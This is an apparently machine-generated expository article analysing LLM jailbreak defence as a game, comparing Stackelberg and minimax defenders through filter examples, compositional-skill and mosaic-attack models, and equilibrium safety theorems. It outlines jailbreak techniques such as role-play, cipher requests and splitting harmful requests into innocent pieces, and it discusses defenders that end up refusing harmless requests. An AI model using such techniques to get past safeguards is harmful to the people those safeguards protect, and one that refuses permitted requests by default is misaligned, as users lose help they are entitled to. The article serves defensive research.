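# Stackelberg and minimax defenders in jailbreak games: when they coincide and when they differ

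## The jailbreak game and what each kind of defender optimises

Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a language model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) describes two common methods, wrapping a harmful request in a hypothetical scenario and drawing the model into an elaborate role-play. Developers train against known jailbreaks, attackers look for new ones, and the cycle repeats.

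Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help the developer decide what to do about this. A jailbreak game has two players: a defender, who decides how the model responds to prompts, and an attacker, who decides which prompts to send. A Stackelberg defender commits to the policy that works best if the attacker studies it and then pursues their own aims. (The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets where one firm fixes its output before a rival does.) A minimax defender picks the policy whose worst case is least bad, without assuming anything about what the attacker wants. If the game is finite, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and both may randomise, the two defenders are equivalent by the minimax theorem. Jailbreak games do not always meet these conditions, and showing where they fail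 requires some notation.

### Players, policies and losses

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for each response to each prompt. A language model is a policy in just this sense: its weights, the numbers that training sets, determine how likely each possible answer is, and the software then draws one answer at random. The defender's loss $\ell(x,y)$ measures how bad a given answer is. In the simplest case it equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, so that the expected loss

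$$L(\pi,x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

is the probability that prompt $x$ draws out a harmful answer.

If the loss counted only harm, the defender could trivially minimise it by refusing every request. Researchers who train models in these games therefore also penalise needless refusals. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and innocent requests to look harmful. It scores when the model answers harmfully or refuses a harmless request.

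The attacker has a payoff too, $U(\pi,x)$. In a zero-sum game $U=L$, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Liu and colleagues set up their game this way, with a single score for each exchange that the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. A strictly opposed attacker can win by making the model produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, and they think this makes the attacker's task too easy to teach the defender much. Their attacker is rewarded only for getting the model to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. This makes their game general-sum, meaning that the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. A game can also be general-sum because the attacker wants to limit its own effort, for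 example by avoiding a long search.

Either player may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the choices a player has available: $p$ over the defender's policies, $q$ over the attacker's prompts. The expected loss averages over both,

$$L(p,q)=\sum_{\pi}\sum_{x} p(\pi)\,q(x)\,L(\pi,x),$$

and $U(p,q)$ averages the attacker's payoff in the same way. A player who puts all the probability on one choice is using a pure strategy.

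### The two-filter game

Most of the arithmetic uses one small example. The defender's model sits behind a filter, a program that screens incoming prompts, and the defender can run filter A or filter B but not both at once. The attacker has two families of attack, each a recipe for writing prompts. Family 1 could be role-play, for instance, and family 2 requests in a cipher. Each entry is the probability that an attack succeeds, which is the defender's loss.

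| | Attack family 1 | Attack family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Filter B** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The numbers are made up for illustration. Filter A is very good against family 1 but poor against family 2. Filter B is mediocre against family 1 and decent against family 2, so neither filter is better against both families. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker's payoff is the probability of success, which makes the game zero-sum.

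### Two orders of play

Within a single exchange of a jailbreak game, the attacker moves first, since a model cannot answer a prompt it has not received. In Liu and colleagues' description, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender then samples a response to it.

Over the life of a deployed model, the order is reversed. The developer trains the model, fixes its weights and releases it before the attacker starts searching for prompts that work against it. The policy already contains a distribution over answers to every possible prompt, so the defender has made its choice before the attacker writes one. This makes the defender a leader in Stackelberg's sense, and the attacker a follower.

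The two are easy to confuse on the page, because the notation for one can look like the notation for the other. Restated in losses, the objective that Liu and colleagues write down is

$$\max_q \min_p L(p,q),$$

with the attacker's choice on the outside. Read literally as an order of commitment, it describes an attacker who settles on a distribution over prompts and a defender who then tunes the policy to it. A developer who trains against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks is in roughly that position. The leader's problem in a zero-sum game has the operations the other way round, $\min_p\max_q L(p,q)$, and its value can never be the lower of the two, since whoever chooses second has more to go on.

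Han and Zhu use "leader" in a narrower sense, for a defender who commits to one reply at a time in a conversation. After the attacker's opening prompt, in each round the defender commits to a reply, which the attacker reads before writing a follow-up. In their example, the attacker asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot. The model declines and offers a safer tip, and the attacker then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. A refusal would have ended the matter, but the redirection kept the conversation going and gave the attacker something to build on in the next prompt. A deployed policy is a larger commitment because it covers the replies to every conversation in advance. One game-theoretic model can contain both kinds of leadership if $x$ stands for the attacker's whole plan for the conversation, including follow-ups, since the policy still comes before $x$.

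### A known mixture and a hidden draw

A defender can lead only if it cannot go back on its commitment and the attacker, as the follower, sees that commitment before moving. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) sets these two requirements for any Stackelberg model. Fixed weights come close to meeting the first, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists frozen weights as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment. The match is imperfect because developers update their models, so the commitment holds only while a given version stays in service, which is typically long enough for an attacker to work on it.

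Conitzer distinguishes two ways for the leader to randomise, which differ in what the follower sees. The leader can commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the follower learns only the probabilities, or pick a pure strategy at random and commit to that, in which case the follower also learns which one was picked.

In the two-filter game, the defender's loss depends on whether the attacker can see which filter is running. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each prompt to decide which filter screens it. An attacker who knows about the coin but cannot see how it lands must choose one family for both filters. Family 1 succeeds with probability $\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.3$ and family 2 with probability $\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.45$, so the attacker uses family 2 and the defender loses 0.45. If the attacker can see which filter is running before choosing, it uses family 2 against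 filter A and family 1 against filter B, and the loss rises to $\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.6$. Against this attacker, the defender would do better to run filter B all the time, which limits the loss to 0.5.

Sampling from a language model with fixed weights fits the hidden-draw description well. An attacker with a copy of the weights can compute the probability of any answer to any prompt, and an attacker without one can estimate the probabilities of common answers by repeating the prompt, but neither knows which answer the server will draw next. The description no longer fits if the operator has the model always give its most likely answer, because the policy is then deterministic.

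If the defender tosses a fresh coin for each attempt, the mixture that is best against a single attempt is also best against ten, because the chance of at least one success in ten rises with the chance per attempt. At a loss of 0.45 per attempt, the attacker still succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability $1-0.55^{10}$, or about 99.7 per cent. This reasoning no longer applies if the defender tosses the coin once and leaves the chosen filter running, since the attacker can then learn from early failures which filter is there.

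The assumption that the attacker observes the policy is open to doubt. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied airport patrols and air marshals in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. They point out that some attackers will not conduct surveillance and that some defences, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. A game of simultaneous moves may model these cases better. Language models seem easier to observe because probing one takes only a few queries, though a filter that the operator never mentions is somewhat like an undercover officer.

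### What each defender minimises

A best response is a choice that is optimal for one player given what the other does. For the attacker facing a mixed strategy $p$, the best-responding prompts are

$$BR(p)=\arg\max_x U(p,x),$$

and for the defender facing $q$ they are the strategies that minimise $L(p,q)$. In the two-filter game family 2 is the best response to filter A, filter B to family 2, family 1 to filter B, and filter A to family 1, which leads back to the start.

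A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(p^*,q^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$L(p^*,q^*)\le L(p,q^*)\ \text{ for all } p,\qquad U(p^*,q^*)\ge U(p^*,q)\ \text{ for all } q.$$

The two-filter game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because the best responses form a cycle. It must have one in mixed strategies, because John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. A defender playing its equilibrium strategy takes the attacker's behaviour as given and does not expect a change in its own policy to alter it.

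The minimax strategy drops every assumption about the attacker's motives:

$$p^{M}\in\arg\min_p\max_x L(p,x).$$

The defender only needs to take the maximum over single prompts, because a mixture of prompts does an average amount of damage and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) recommends the minimax strategy to a conservative player who wants a guarantee without assuming that the opponent is rational. The guarantee holds even if the attacker plays badly or has a different goal.

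The attacker-minimising strategy has nearly the same formula, with the attacker's payoff in place of the defender's loss:

$$p^{A}\in\arg\min_p\max_x U(p,x).$$

This defender wants the attacker to do badly and ignores its own loss. In a zero-sum game $U=L$, so hurting the attacker is the same as reducing the defender's own loss. In other games the two goals are distinct, but the names used in the literature make this easy to miss. Korzhyk and colleagues call the attacker-minimising strategy "minimax", while Shoham and Leyton-Brown call what we call the minimax strategy "maxmin", because they use payoffs rather than losses.

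An example from Korzhyk and colleagues, restated in losses, shows that minimising the attacker's payoff and minimising the defender's worst-case loss can require different strategies. A defender can guard one of three targets. The defender loses 3 if the attacker hits an unguarded target, and 2, 1 or 0 if the attacker hits target 1, 2 or 3 while it is guarded. The attacker gets 1 for hitting any unguarded target and 0 for hitting a guarded one. The attacker-minimising strategy guards each target a third of the time, which limits the attacker's expected payoff to 2/3. The minimax strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, because guarding reduces the loss least at target 1, so equalising the expected losses requires guarding it most often. Its worst-case expected loss is 27/11, about 2.45, compared with about 2.67 for an attack on target 1 under equal guarding.

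That leaves the Stackelberg strategy, which uses both payoffs:

$$p^{S}\in\arg\min_p\ \min_{x\in BR(p)} L(p,x).$$

The defender considers each $p$, works out how the attacker would respond to it, and picks the $p$ that leads to the smallest loss. When several prompts suit the attacker equally well, the inner minimum selects the one that hurts the defender least, a convention known as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the defender can generally induce this choice by shifting its probabilities slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers it. In the three-target game, the Stackelberg strategy is to guard all targets equally, and the attacker chooses target 3, giving the defender a loss of 2. The defender can get as close to 2 as it likes without relying on the tie-breaking convention by guarding target 3 very slightly less than the others. Garrido-Merchán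 also gives the weak version, which resolves ties against the defender by replacing the inner minimum with a maximum.

A Stackelberg defender has to know the attacker's payoff to predict the response, while the attacker, as Korzhyk and colleagues observe, needs to know only the strategy the defender has committed to. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) models this asymmetry, for example with a game ranger who plans patrols from a prediction of where the elephants are, against poachers who may know where they actually are. The ranger's plan is optimal for the predicted state, but the poachers respond to the true one. A developer who misjudges what jailbreakers want likewise plans for the wrong response. If the attacker in the three-target game turned out to value target 1 slightly more than the others, a defender who guarded all three equally would lose 2.67, which is more than the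 minimax defender can lose to any attacker.

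## Why the two defenders coincide in finite zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the attacker's best response is whatever hurts the defender most. This alone makes the Stackelberg and minimax strategies the same. A harder result, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, shows that the defender loses nothing by moving first, which makes the same strategy a Nash strategy as well. A jailbreak game can satisfy the premises of one result but not the other.

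### The best response is the worst case

The Stackelberg defender minimises $L(p,x)$ on the assumption that $x$ is one of the attacker's best responses, $BR(p)$. When $U=L$, these are the prompts that do the most damage against $p$. They all do the same amount of damage, so there is no tie to break:

$$\min_{x\in BR(p)} L(p,x)=\max_x L(p,x).$$

What remains is $\min_p\max_x L(p,x)$, which is the minimax defender's problem. The strong and weak versions of Stackelberg equilibrium also merge.

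*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same short proof for a leader who maximises. The proof also works for a defender that cannot randomise, because it doesn't depend on probabilities, convexity or any theorem. In the two-filter game, a Stackelberg defender restricted to one filter expects to lose 0.7 with filter A and 0.5 with filter B, so it runs filter B. A minimax defender compares the same two numbers and runs the same filter.

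### Solving the two-filter game

Although the two defenders agree on filter B, a defender that cannot randomise still does worse by moving first. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would answer family 1 with filter A, for an attack success rate of 0.1, and family 2 with filter B, for a rate of 0.2. The attacker would therefore choose family 2 and secure only 0.2. The defender loses 0.5 when it moves first and 0.2 when the attacker does, so the duality gap is 0.3.

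Now let the defender run filter A with probability $p$, drawing afresh for each prompt and keeping the draw hidden. Its expected losses are

$$\text{family 1: } 0.5-0.4p,\qquad \text{family 2: } 0.2+0.5p.$$

The first falls and the second rises as $p$ increases, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. They are equal at $p=\tfrac13$, where both families succeed with probability $\tfrac{11}{30}$, or about 0.367.

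If the attacker commits first and uses family 1 with probability $q$, the defender's losses are $0.7-0.6q$ with filter A and $0.2+0.3q$ with filter B. The attacker maximises the smaller of these by making them equal, which gives $q=\tfrac59$ and a loss of 0.367, the same as before. Randomising therefore lowers the defender's loss as first mover from 0.5 to 0.367 and raises the attacker's guarantee from 0.2 to the same value.

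There is a way to check that 0.367 is the best the defender can do without searching over every mixture. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities of the two filters and $v$ for a level of loss that the defender hopes to guarantee. The guarantee holds if

$$0.1p_A+0.5p_B\le v,\qquad 0.7p_A+0.2p_B\le v.$$

If we multiply the first inequality by $\tfrac59$ and the second by $\tfrac49$ and add them, $p_A$ and $p_B$ both have the coefficient $\tfrac{11}{30}$ on the left. The probabilities sum to 1, so $\tfrac{11}{30}\le v$, and no mixture can guarantee less than $\tfrac{11}{30}$. The multipliers $\tfrac59$ and $\tfrac49$ are the attacker's optimal probabilities.

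### The minimax theorem

The same calculation works for a game of any finite size. Number the defender's policies $i$ and the attacks $j$, and write $L_{ij}$ for the loss when policy $i$ meets attack $j$. The defender's problem is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

$$\text{minimise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_iL_{ij}\le v\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,\quad p_i\ge 0.$$

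The attacker's problem, if it commits first, is

$$\text{maximise } u\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j q_jL_{ij}\ge u\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_j q_j=1,\quad q_j\ge 0.$$

Take any $p,v$ that satisfy the first set of constraints and any $q,u$ that satisfy the second. Averaging the constraints gives

$$u=\sum_i p_i\,u\ \le\ \sum_i\sum_j p_iL_{ij}q_j\ \le\ \sum_j q_j\,v=v,$$

so what the attacker can secure by moving first never exceeds what the defender can guarantee by moving first. To show that the best values are equal, von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, uses the fact that the second program is the dual of the first. Its variables are multipliers for the defender's constraints, and solving it means finding the multipliers that give the strongest lower bound on $v$. The duality theorem of linear programming states that if both programs have solutions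 satisfying their constraints, their best values are equal. Both do here, because any probabilities will serve if $v$ is large enough and $u$ small enough. Hence

$$\min_p\max_q L(p,q)=\max_q\min_p L(p,q).$$

This common number is the value of the game.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the duality theorem and the minimax theorem as equivalent, with each following from the other by a simple reduction. von Stengel notes that George Dantzig's classic derivation of duality from the minimax theorem fails in some cases, and that later authors had to repair it. The argument above doesn't have this problem because it derives the minimax theorem from duality. Duality has its own standard proof from Farkas's lemma, a result about when linear equations have solutions in nonnegative numbers.

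The duality proof is short, but it doesn't show where randomising matters. A proof by Lynn Loomis, which von Stengel thinks should be standard in textbooks, does show this. It uses induction on the total number of policies and attacks. The base case, with one policy and one attack, is trivial.

For a larger game, let $p$ and $q$ be the defender and attacker strategies that achieve the best values $v$ and $u$, respectively. If every attack does exactly $v$ against $p$ and every policy loses exactly $u$ against $q$, then $L(p,q)$ equals both numbers, so $u=v$. Otherwise, some attack does strictly less than $v$ against $p$, or some policy loses strictly more than $u$ against $q$. The two cases are symmetric, so suppose the first holds. Deleting that attack leaves a smaller game, which by the induction hypothesis has a value $w$ that some defender strategy $\bar p$ achieves. Removing an attack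 cannot help the attacker, so $w\le u$ and $w\le v$.

Suppose $w$ were strictly less than $v$. The defender could then play

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,\bar p$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Against each remaining attack it would lose at most $(1-\varepsilon)v+\varepsilon w$, which is below $v$. The deleted attack was already strictly below $v$ and would stay there if $\varepsilon$ were small enough. The defender would thus have a guarantee better than $v$, although $v$ was the best possible. So $w=v$, and since $w\le u\le v$, all three are equal.

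The argument requires that the defender can play the mixture of $p$ and $\bar p$, so the defender's set of strategies must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Suppose the defender always runs filter B. Family 1 then succeeds with probability 0.5 and family 2 with only 0.2. Filter A would be better against family 1 alone, so the defender should shift a little probability towards A, which lowers the loss on family 1 but raises the loss on family 2. It can keep improving in this way until $p=\tfrac13$. Without mixing, it can only switch to A completely, and then family 2 succeeds with probability 0.7.

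### The Nash strategy, and an attacker who may not be watching

Let $p^*$ and $q^*$ be optimal for the two programs and let $V$ be the value of the game. Then

$$L(p^*,q)\le V\le L(p,q^*)\quad\text{for all } p,q.$$

Setting $p=p^*$ and $q=q^*$ shows that $L(p^*,q^*)=V$. The attacker cannot get more than $V$ by deviating from $q^*$, and the defender cannot lose less than $V$ by deviating from $p^*$, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, take any equilibrium $(p',q')$. The loss $L(p',q')$ is the least the defender can suffer against $q'$, so it is at most $V$. It is also the most any attack can inflict against $p'$, so $p'$ guarantees a loss of at most $V$ and is a minimax strategy.

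Any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, a property Korzhyk and colleagues call interchangeability. So even if a game has several equilibria, the defender does not need to know which one the attacker has in mind.

When the two orders of play have equal values, the leader's strategy in any Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, but the leader's and follower's strategies together need not form a Nash equilibrium. Buchanan and colleagues state that they always form a saddle point, which is another name for a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. However, the last two inequalities in their proof both bound the same quantity from below, and neither bounds it from above. In the two-filter game, an attacker who sees the defender playing filter A a third of the time is indifferent between the two families and may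 use family 1 every time. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because a defender that could still change its strategy would always play filter A and lose only 0.1. The attacker has to mix the families in the proportions 5 to 4 to leave the defender with no reason to change.

In a finite zero-sum game, a minimax strategy is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy, so a developer who doubts that the attacker is watching need not choose between the two. Conitzer illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where announcing "rock" in advance would be foolish but announcing that one will play each option a third of the time does no harm.

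The guarantee has a drawback if the attacker is unskilled. The mixture of one third filter A and two thirds filter B loses 0.367 whichever family the attacker uses, so the defender does no better against an attacker who only knows role-play. A defender who was sure of facing such an attacker would run only filter A and lose 0.1.

### Which premise does which job

| Premise | Used to show that the two defenders agree | Used to show that moving first costs nothing |
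|---|---|---|
| The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses | Yes | Yes |
| The defender and the attacker can randomise | No | Yes |
| Each player has finitely many choices | Only so that a worst attack exists | Yes, in the proofs above |
| The attacker sees the probabilities but not the draws | Yes, if the defender randomises | Yes |

The first premise plays a different role in each column. The minimax theorem is about a single table of losses, and it holds for that table whatever the attacker wants. But an attacker with other aims may not choose the attack that maximises the defender's loss, and then the theorem's equality no longer describes what happens when the players swap turns. Other aims threaten the agreement between the two defenders more directly, because the Stackelberg defender plans for the response it expects, while the minimax defender still plans for the worst one.

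If the Stackelberg and minimax defenders cannot randomise, they still choose the same policy as each other, as they did with filter B, but they may now do worse because they have to choose first.

If the attacker sees each draw, randomising no longer helps, and a Stackelberg defender goes back to always running filter B. A minimax defender reaches the same answer only if its worst case includes attackers who can see the draw.

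The requirement of finitely many choices is the least troubling of the four. Later theorems, such as Maurice Sion's of 1958, replace it with weaker conditions, and a language model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite anyway. But the defender's linear program needs a constraint for each prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, there are $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Conitzer notes that computers can solve linear programs in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, but this one is too large even to write down. For real models, the theorem establishes that an optimal mixture exists but gives no practical way to compute it.

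### The compositional-skills game

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak game simple enough to solve by hand. A harmful intent $i$ is drawn with fixed probability $\mu_i$, and the attacker chooses one of $N$ combinations of "skills", such as metaphor, role-play or writing in verse, to hide it. The language model writes a response, and a filter reads the prompt and response and decides whether to reject the request. In the simplified version, the attacker gets 1 if the filter lets the request through and 0 otherwise. The defender loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

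The defender moves first, dividing a limited budget of effort $c$ among all pairs of intent and combination. In the basic case, effort $r_{is}$ on intent $i$ and combination $s$ catches that attack with probability $r_{is}$, up to 1. For each intent, the attacker then picks the combination least likely to be detected.

Because the attacker goes for the weakest point, uneven effort across the combinations for one intent is wasted. The defender should spread whatever it spends on an intent evenly, so that one unit of effort raises the detection rate for that intent by $1/N$ and reduces the total loss by $\mu_i/N$. This is largest for the most common intent, so the whole budget goes there. If $c\le N$, the value is

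$$1-\frac{c}{N}\,\max_i\mu_i.$$

*Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) presented an earlier version of the model, with $\sum_i\mu_i^2$ in place of $\max_i\mu_i$. The sum describes a defender who divides the budget among intents in proportion to how common they are. With two intents of probability 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is 0.58 and the maximum is 0.7, so the defender catches more attacks by concentrating the budget on the first intent. The 2026 formula, which uses the maximum, is therefore the right one.

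Wu, Zhang and colleagues solve the game only with the defender moving first. Suppose instead that the attacker moves first and commits to choosing uniformly among the $N$ combinations, whatever the intent. A unit of effort on any combination for intent $i$ then catches at most a further $\mu_i/N$ of all attacks, so the defender, knowing the attacker's strategy, can reduce the loss by at most $\tfrac{c}{N}\max_i\mu_i$. The attacker can therefore guarantee the same value by moving first as the defender can, and the order of play doesn't matter.

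Here the convexity comes from the budget. Effort is divisible, so the average of two allocations within the budget is also within the budget, and the defender does not need to randomize between them. The equality also holds in the more general version of the model, where effort against one combination also partly protects against others. Detection rates are still linear in effort until they reach their cap of 1, so the loss is a convex function of the allocation, which is enough for Sion's theorem to apply.

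The defender can still do badly when the game has the same value whichever player moves first. Wu and colleagues simulate a game with six intents, 30 combinations and a defender's budget of 10. If the intents are equally likely, the attacker succeeds with probability $1-\tfrac{10}{30}\cdot\tfrac16$, or about 0.94. The number of combinations also grows quickly as the attacker stacks more skills. Ten skills give 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the same budget has to cover them all. Wu and colleagues add that heavy disguise makes the model's answers less useful to the attacker, so beyond some point stacking more skills doesn't help the attacker.

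They also propose a much better defence, which deceives the attacker about where the filter is weak. The defender might appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless and uninformative answer, so that the attacker mistakes this for a weak point and concentrates on it. The defender then needs only one unit of effort per intent, placed on the decoy. With six intents and a budget of 10, it catches everything, and its loss falls from 0.94 to 0.

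This does not contradict the minimax theorem, because the attacker is responding to a policy that the defender is not playing. The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps believing the false signals. An attacker who checked whether the answers were useful could discover the decoy and look elsewhere, and a defender who had used its whole budget on decoys would have left the other 29 combinations unprotected.

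## When the model can choose every answer separately

In the two-filter game, the defender has to screen both families of attack with the same filter. If it could recognise the family of each incoming prompt, it would run filter A on family 1 and filter B on family 2, and the attacks would succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The worst case would be 0.2, compared with 0.367 for the best mixture of filters, and the defender would not need to randomise.

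A language model also reads each prompt before it answers. If it can choose each answer without affecting the others, the order of play stops mattering, for a much simpler reason than the one the minimax theorem gives.

### One policy that is best at every prompt

A policy is tabular if we can write it as a table with one row of answer probabilities per prompt and fill in each row however we like. The loss on prompt $x$ then depends only on row $x$, and the smallest loss the defender can achieve there is

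$$m(x)=\min_y \ell(x,y).$$

Let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy that gives a loss-minimising answer to every prompt. If a policy randomises over answers, its loss at a prompt $x$ is an average over those answers, so it cannot be lower than the smallest possible loss $m(x)$. Therefore $L(\pi,x)\ge m(x)=L(\pi^\circ,x)$ for every policy $\pi$, and no policy does better than $\pi^\circ$ at any prompt.

If the defender moves first, it plays $\pi^\circ$ and the attacker picks the prompt where $m(x)$ is largest. If the attacker moves first with a distribution $q$, the defender minimises each term of $\sum_x q(x)L(\pi,x)$ separately. The total is $\sum_x q(x)m(x)$, and the attacker makes this as large as possible by putting all the probability on the same worst prompt. Hence

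$$\min_\pi\max_x L(\pi,x)=\max_x m(x)=\max_q\min_\pi L(\pi,q).$$

Neither player has to randomise. For the two-filter game, being able to tell the families apart gives the defender four policies where it had two:

| | Attack family 1 | Attack family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A for both** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Filter B for both** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **A for family 1, B for family 2** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **B for family 1, A for family 2** | 0.5 | 0.7 |

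The third row is at least as good as every other row in both columns. Its worst case, 0.2, equals the defender's loss in the original game when the attacker had to commit openly to one family. The defender commits to its policy before the attacker moves, but its response under that policy depends on the prompt, so it still gets the advantage of moving second.

The third row is not the only minimax strategy. A defender that ran filter A on family 1 only three-quarters of the time would lose $0.5-0.4(0.75)=0.2$ there, and its worst case would still be 0.2. A minimax defender can therefore have some avoidable loss on prompts that are not the worst ones, which affects what an equilibrium can guarantee.

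### Identical text, different intentions

So far the loss has depended only on the prompt and the answer. But a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller could come from a carer or from a poisoner, and the same answer is harmless in one case and harmful in the other. Suppose the losses are as follows (the numbers are again made up):

| | Harmful sender | Harmless sender |
|---|---|---|
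| **Answer** | 1 | 0 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0.5 |

A defender that knew the sender's intent would lose nothing. One that sees only the text faces a game like the original two-filter game, where neither row is better in both columns. If the attacker decides which kind of sender appears, a defender that cannot randomise should refuse and lose 0.5. A defender that answers a third of the time loses only $\tfrac13$ on average against either sender. The attacker can guarantee the same average loss by committing first to a harmful sender a third of the time. Hidden intent therefore makes randomising useful again, but a player that can randomise still does no worse by moving first.

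*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this equality for whole conversations. The paper studies mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. The attacker knows the intent and sees the whole conversation, while the defender sees only some of the text. An attacker's plan is an intent and a prompt for every possible history, and a defender's plan is an answer to everything the defender might observe. With finitely many turns, prompts, answers and intents, there are finitely many plans, so the game can be written as one large table of losses and the minimax theorem applies. The game also has a value if chance draws the intent with fixed probabilities.

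When the model cannot see a sender's intent, the attacker's choices link the prompts. If several prompts could carry a harmful request, the best reply to each depends on what share of its senders are harmful, and an attacker who moves harmful requests from one prompt to another changes both shares. No single policy is then best at every prompt against every attacker.

La Malfa and colleagues also show that a defender that accepts no risk of harm may have to refuse harmless users. They call a prompt ambiguous if answering it helps the user in one conversation but completes a harmful combination of answers in another. A defender that sees only the latest prompt cannot tell the two conversations apart, so it must always refuse the prompt to rule out harm. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts does not solve the problem in general, because the prompt that distinguishes the conversations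 may have come earlier.

A running summary of the conversation, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman, can solve it. Their theorem assumes that answering is safe whenever a harmless user needs an answer. This excludes the painkiller case, where the two senders could have written exactly the same conversation. A summary can help distinguish senders only if their conversations differ.

Memory also affects how the defender can randomise. In the minimax theorem, the defender can choose a complete plan at random before the game starts, whereas a language model samples each answer as it goes. The two methods are equivalent if the defender remembers everything it has seen and said, but not if it forgets some of it.

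For example, suppose that two facts are harmless apart and dangerous together. A user asks for one and then the other but needs only one of them, and the attacker decides which. The defender loses 1 unless it gives the needed fact alone. If it picks one fact at random at the start and gives only that one, it loses 0.5 on average. If it forgets its first reply and tosses a separate coin each time, it can guarantee at most a $\tfrac14$ chance of success, so it loses 0.75 on average. If the attacker instead committed first to making each fact the needed one half the time, the forgetful defender could always give only the first fact and lose 0.5 on average. Moving first therefore raises its loss by 0.25. A model that can read its earlier reply avoids this increase by giving the second fact only if it withheld the first.

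Limited capacity also couples prompts. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to refuse one request can change its answers to others. It has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts, so it cannot store a separate row for each. The original two-filter game is a crude model of this, because one setting applies to both families. Unlike hidden intent, limited capacity can make the defender's set of policies non-convex, in which case the minimax theorem no longer guarantees that the two orders of play have equal values.

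### Three arguments about the equilibrium defender

Several research groups train an attacker model and a defender model against each other and use game theory to describe where the training should end up. Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for their method, Self-RedTeam. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves one with a stronger conclusion. Paulus and colleagues argue that the game in their method, AdvGame, has exactly one equilibrium.

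| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs** | Zero-sum | Any | General-sum, with a penalty for departing from a reference model |
| **Equilibrium** | Nash | Subgame-perfect | Nash |
| **Main premise** | The defender could refuse everything at no loss | Every prompt has a safe reply | The defender can set each answer separately |
| **Conclusion** | The reply to every prompt is safe | Every reply the defender might give is safe | There is exactly one equilibrium |

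### The always-refusing defender

Restated in losses, the game of Liu and colleagues gives the defender a loss of 1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and between $-1$ and 0 for a safe answer, with lower losses for more helpful answers. They conclude in Theorem 1 that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt, including prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, presents this result as following trivially from known game theory.

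Suppose, for contradiction, that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker who always sent $x_0$ would inflict a loss of 1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium loss is at least 1. But a defender that refused every prompt would lose 0 against the same attacker, so the equilibrium defender could gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

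The theorem also follows from the value of the game. Refusing everything guarantees a loss of 0, so the value is at most 0, and an equilibrium defender never loses more than the value on any prompt. The proof uses the always-refusing policy only as a benchmark, but it requires that the defender be free to choose that policy and that the policy's loss never exceed 0.

However, the equilibrium defender may refuse everything. Suppose the attacker sends only a harmful prompt to which no reply is better than a refusal. The defender has no reason to change, and neither does the attacker, because the defender would refuse every other prompt too. La Malfa and colleagues prove a similar result for conversations when the game scores only harmful intents, extending an observation in *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026). As a remedy, *Reflections and Fragments* considers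 only defenders that never fail and chooses the one that is most helpful in its worst case.

In training, Liu and colleagues also penalise needless refusals, so refusing everything no longer scores exactly 0. The proof still works as long as this penalty is no larger than the reward for avoiding harm.

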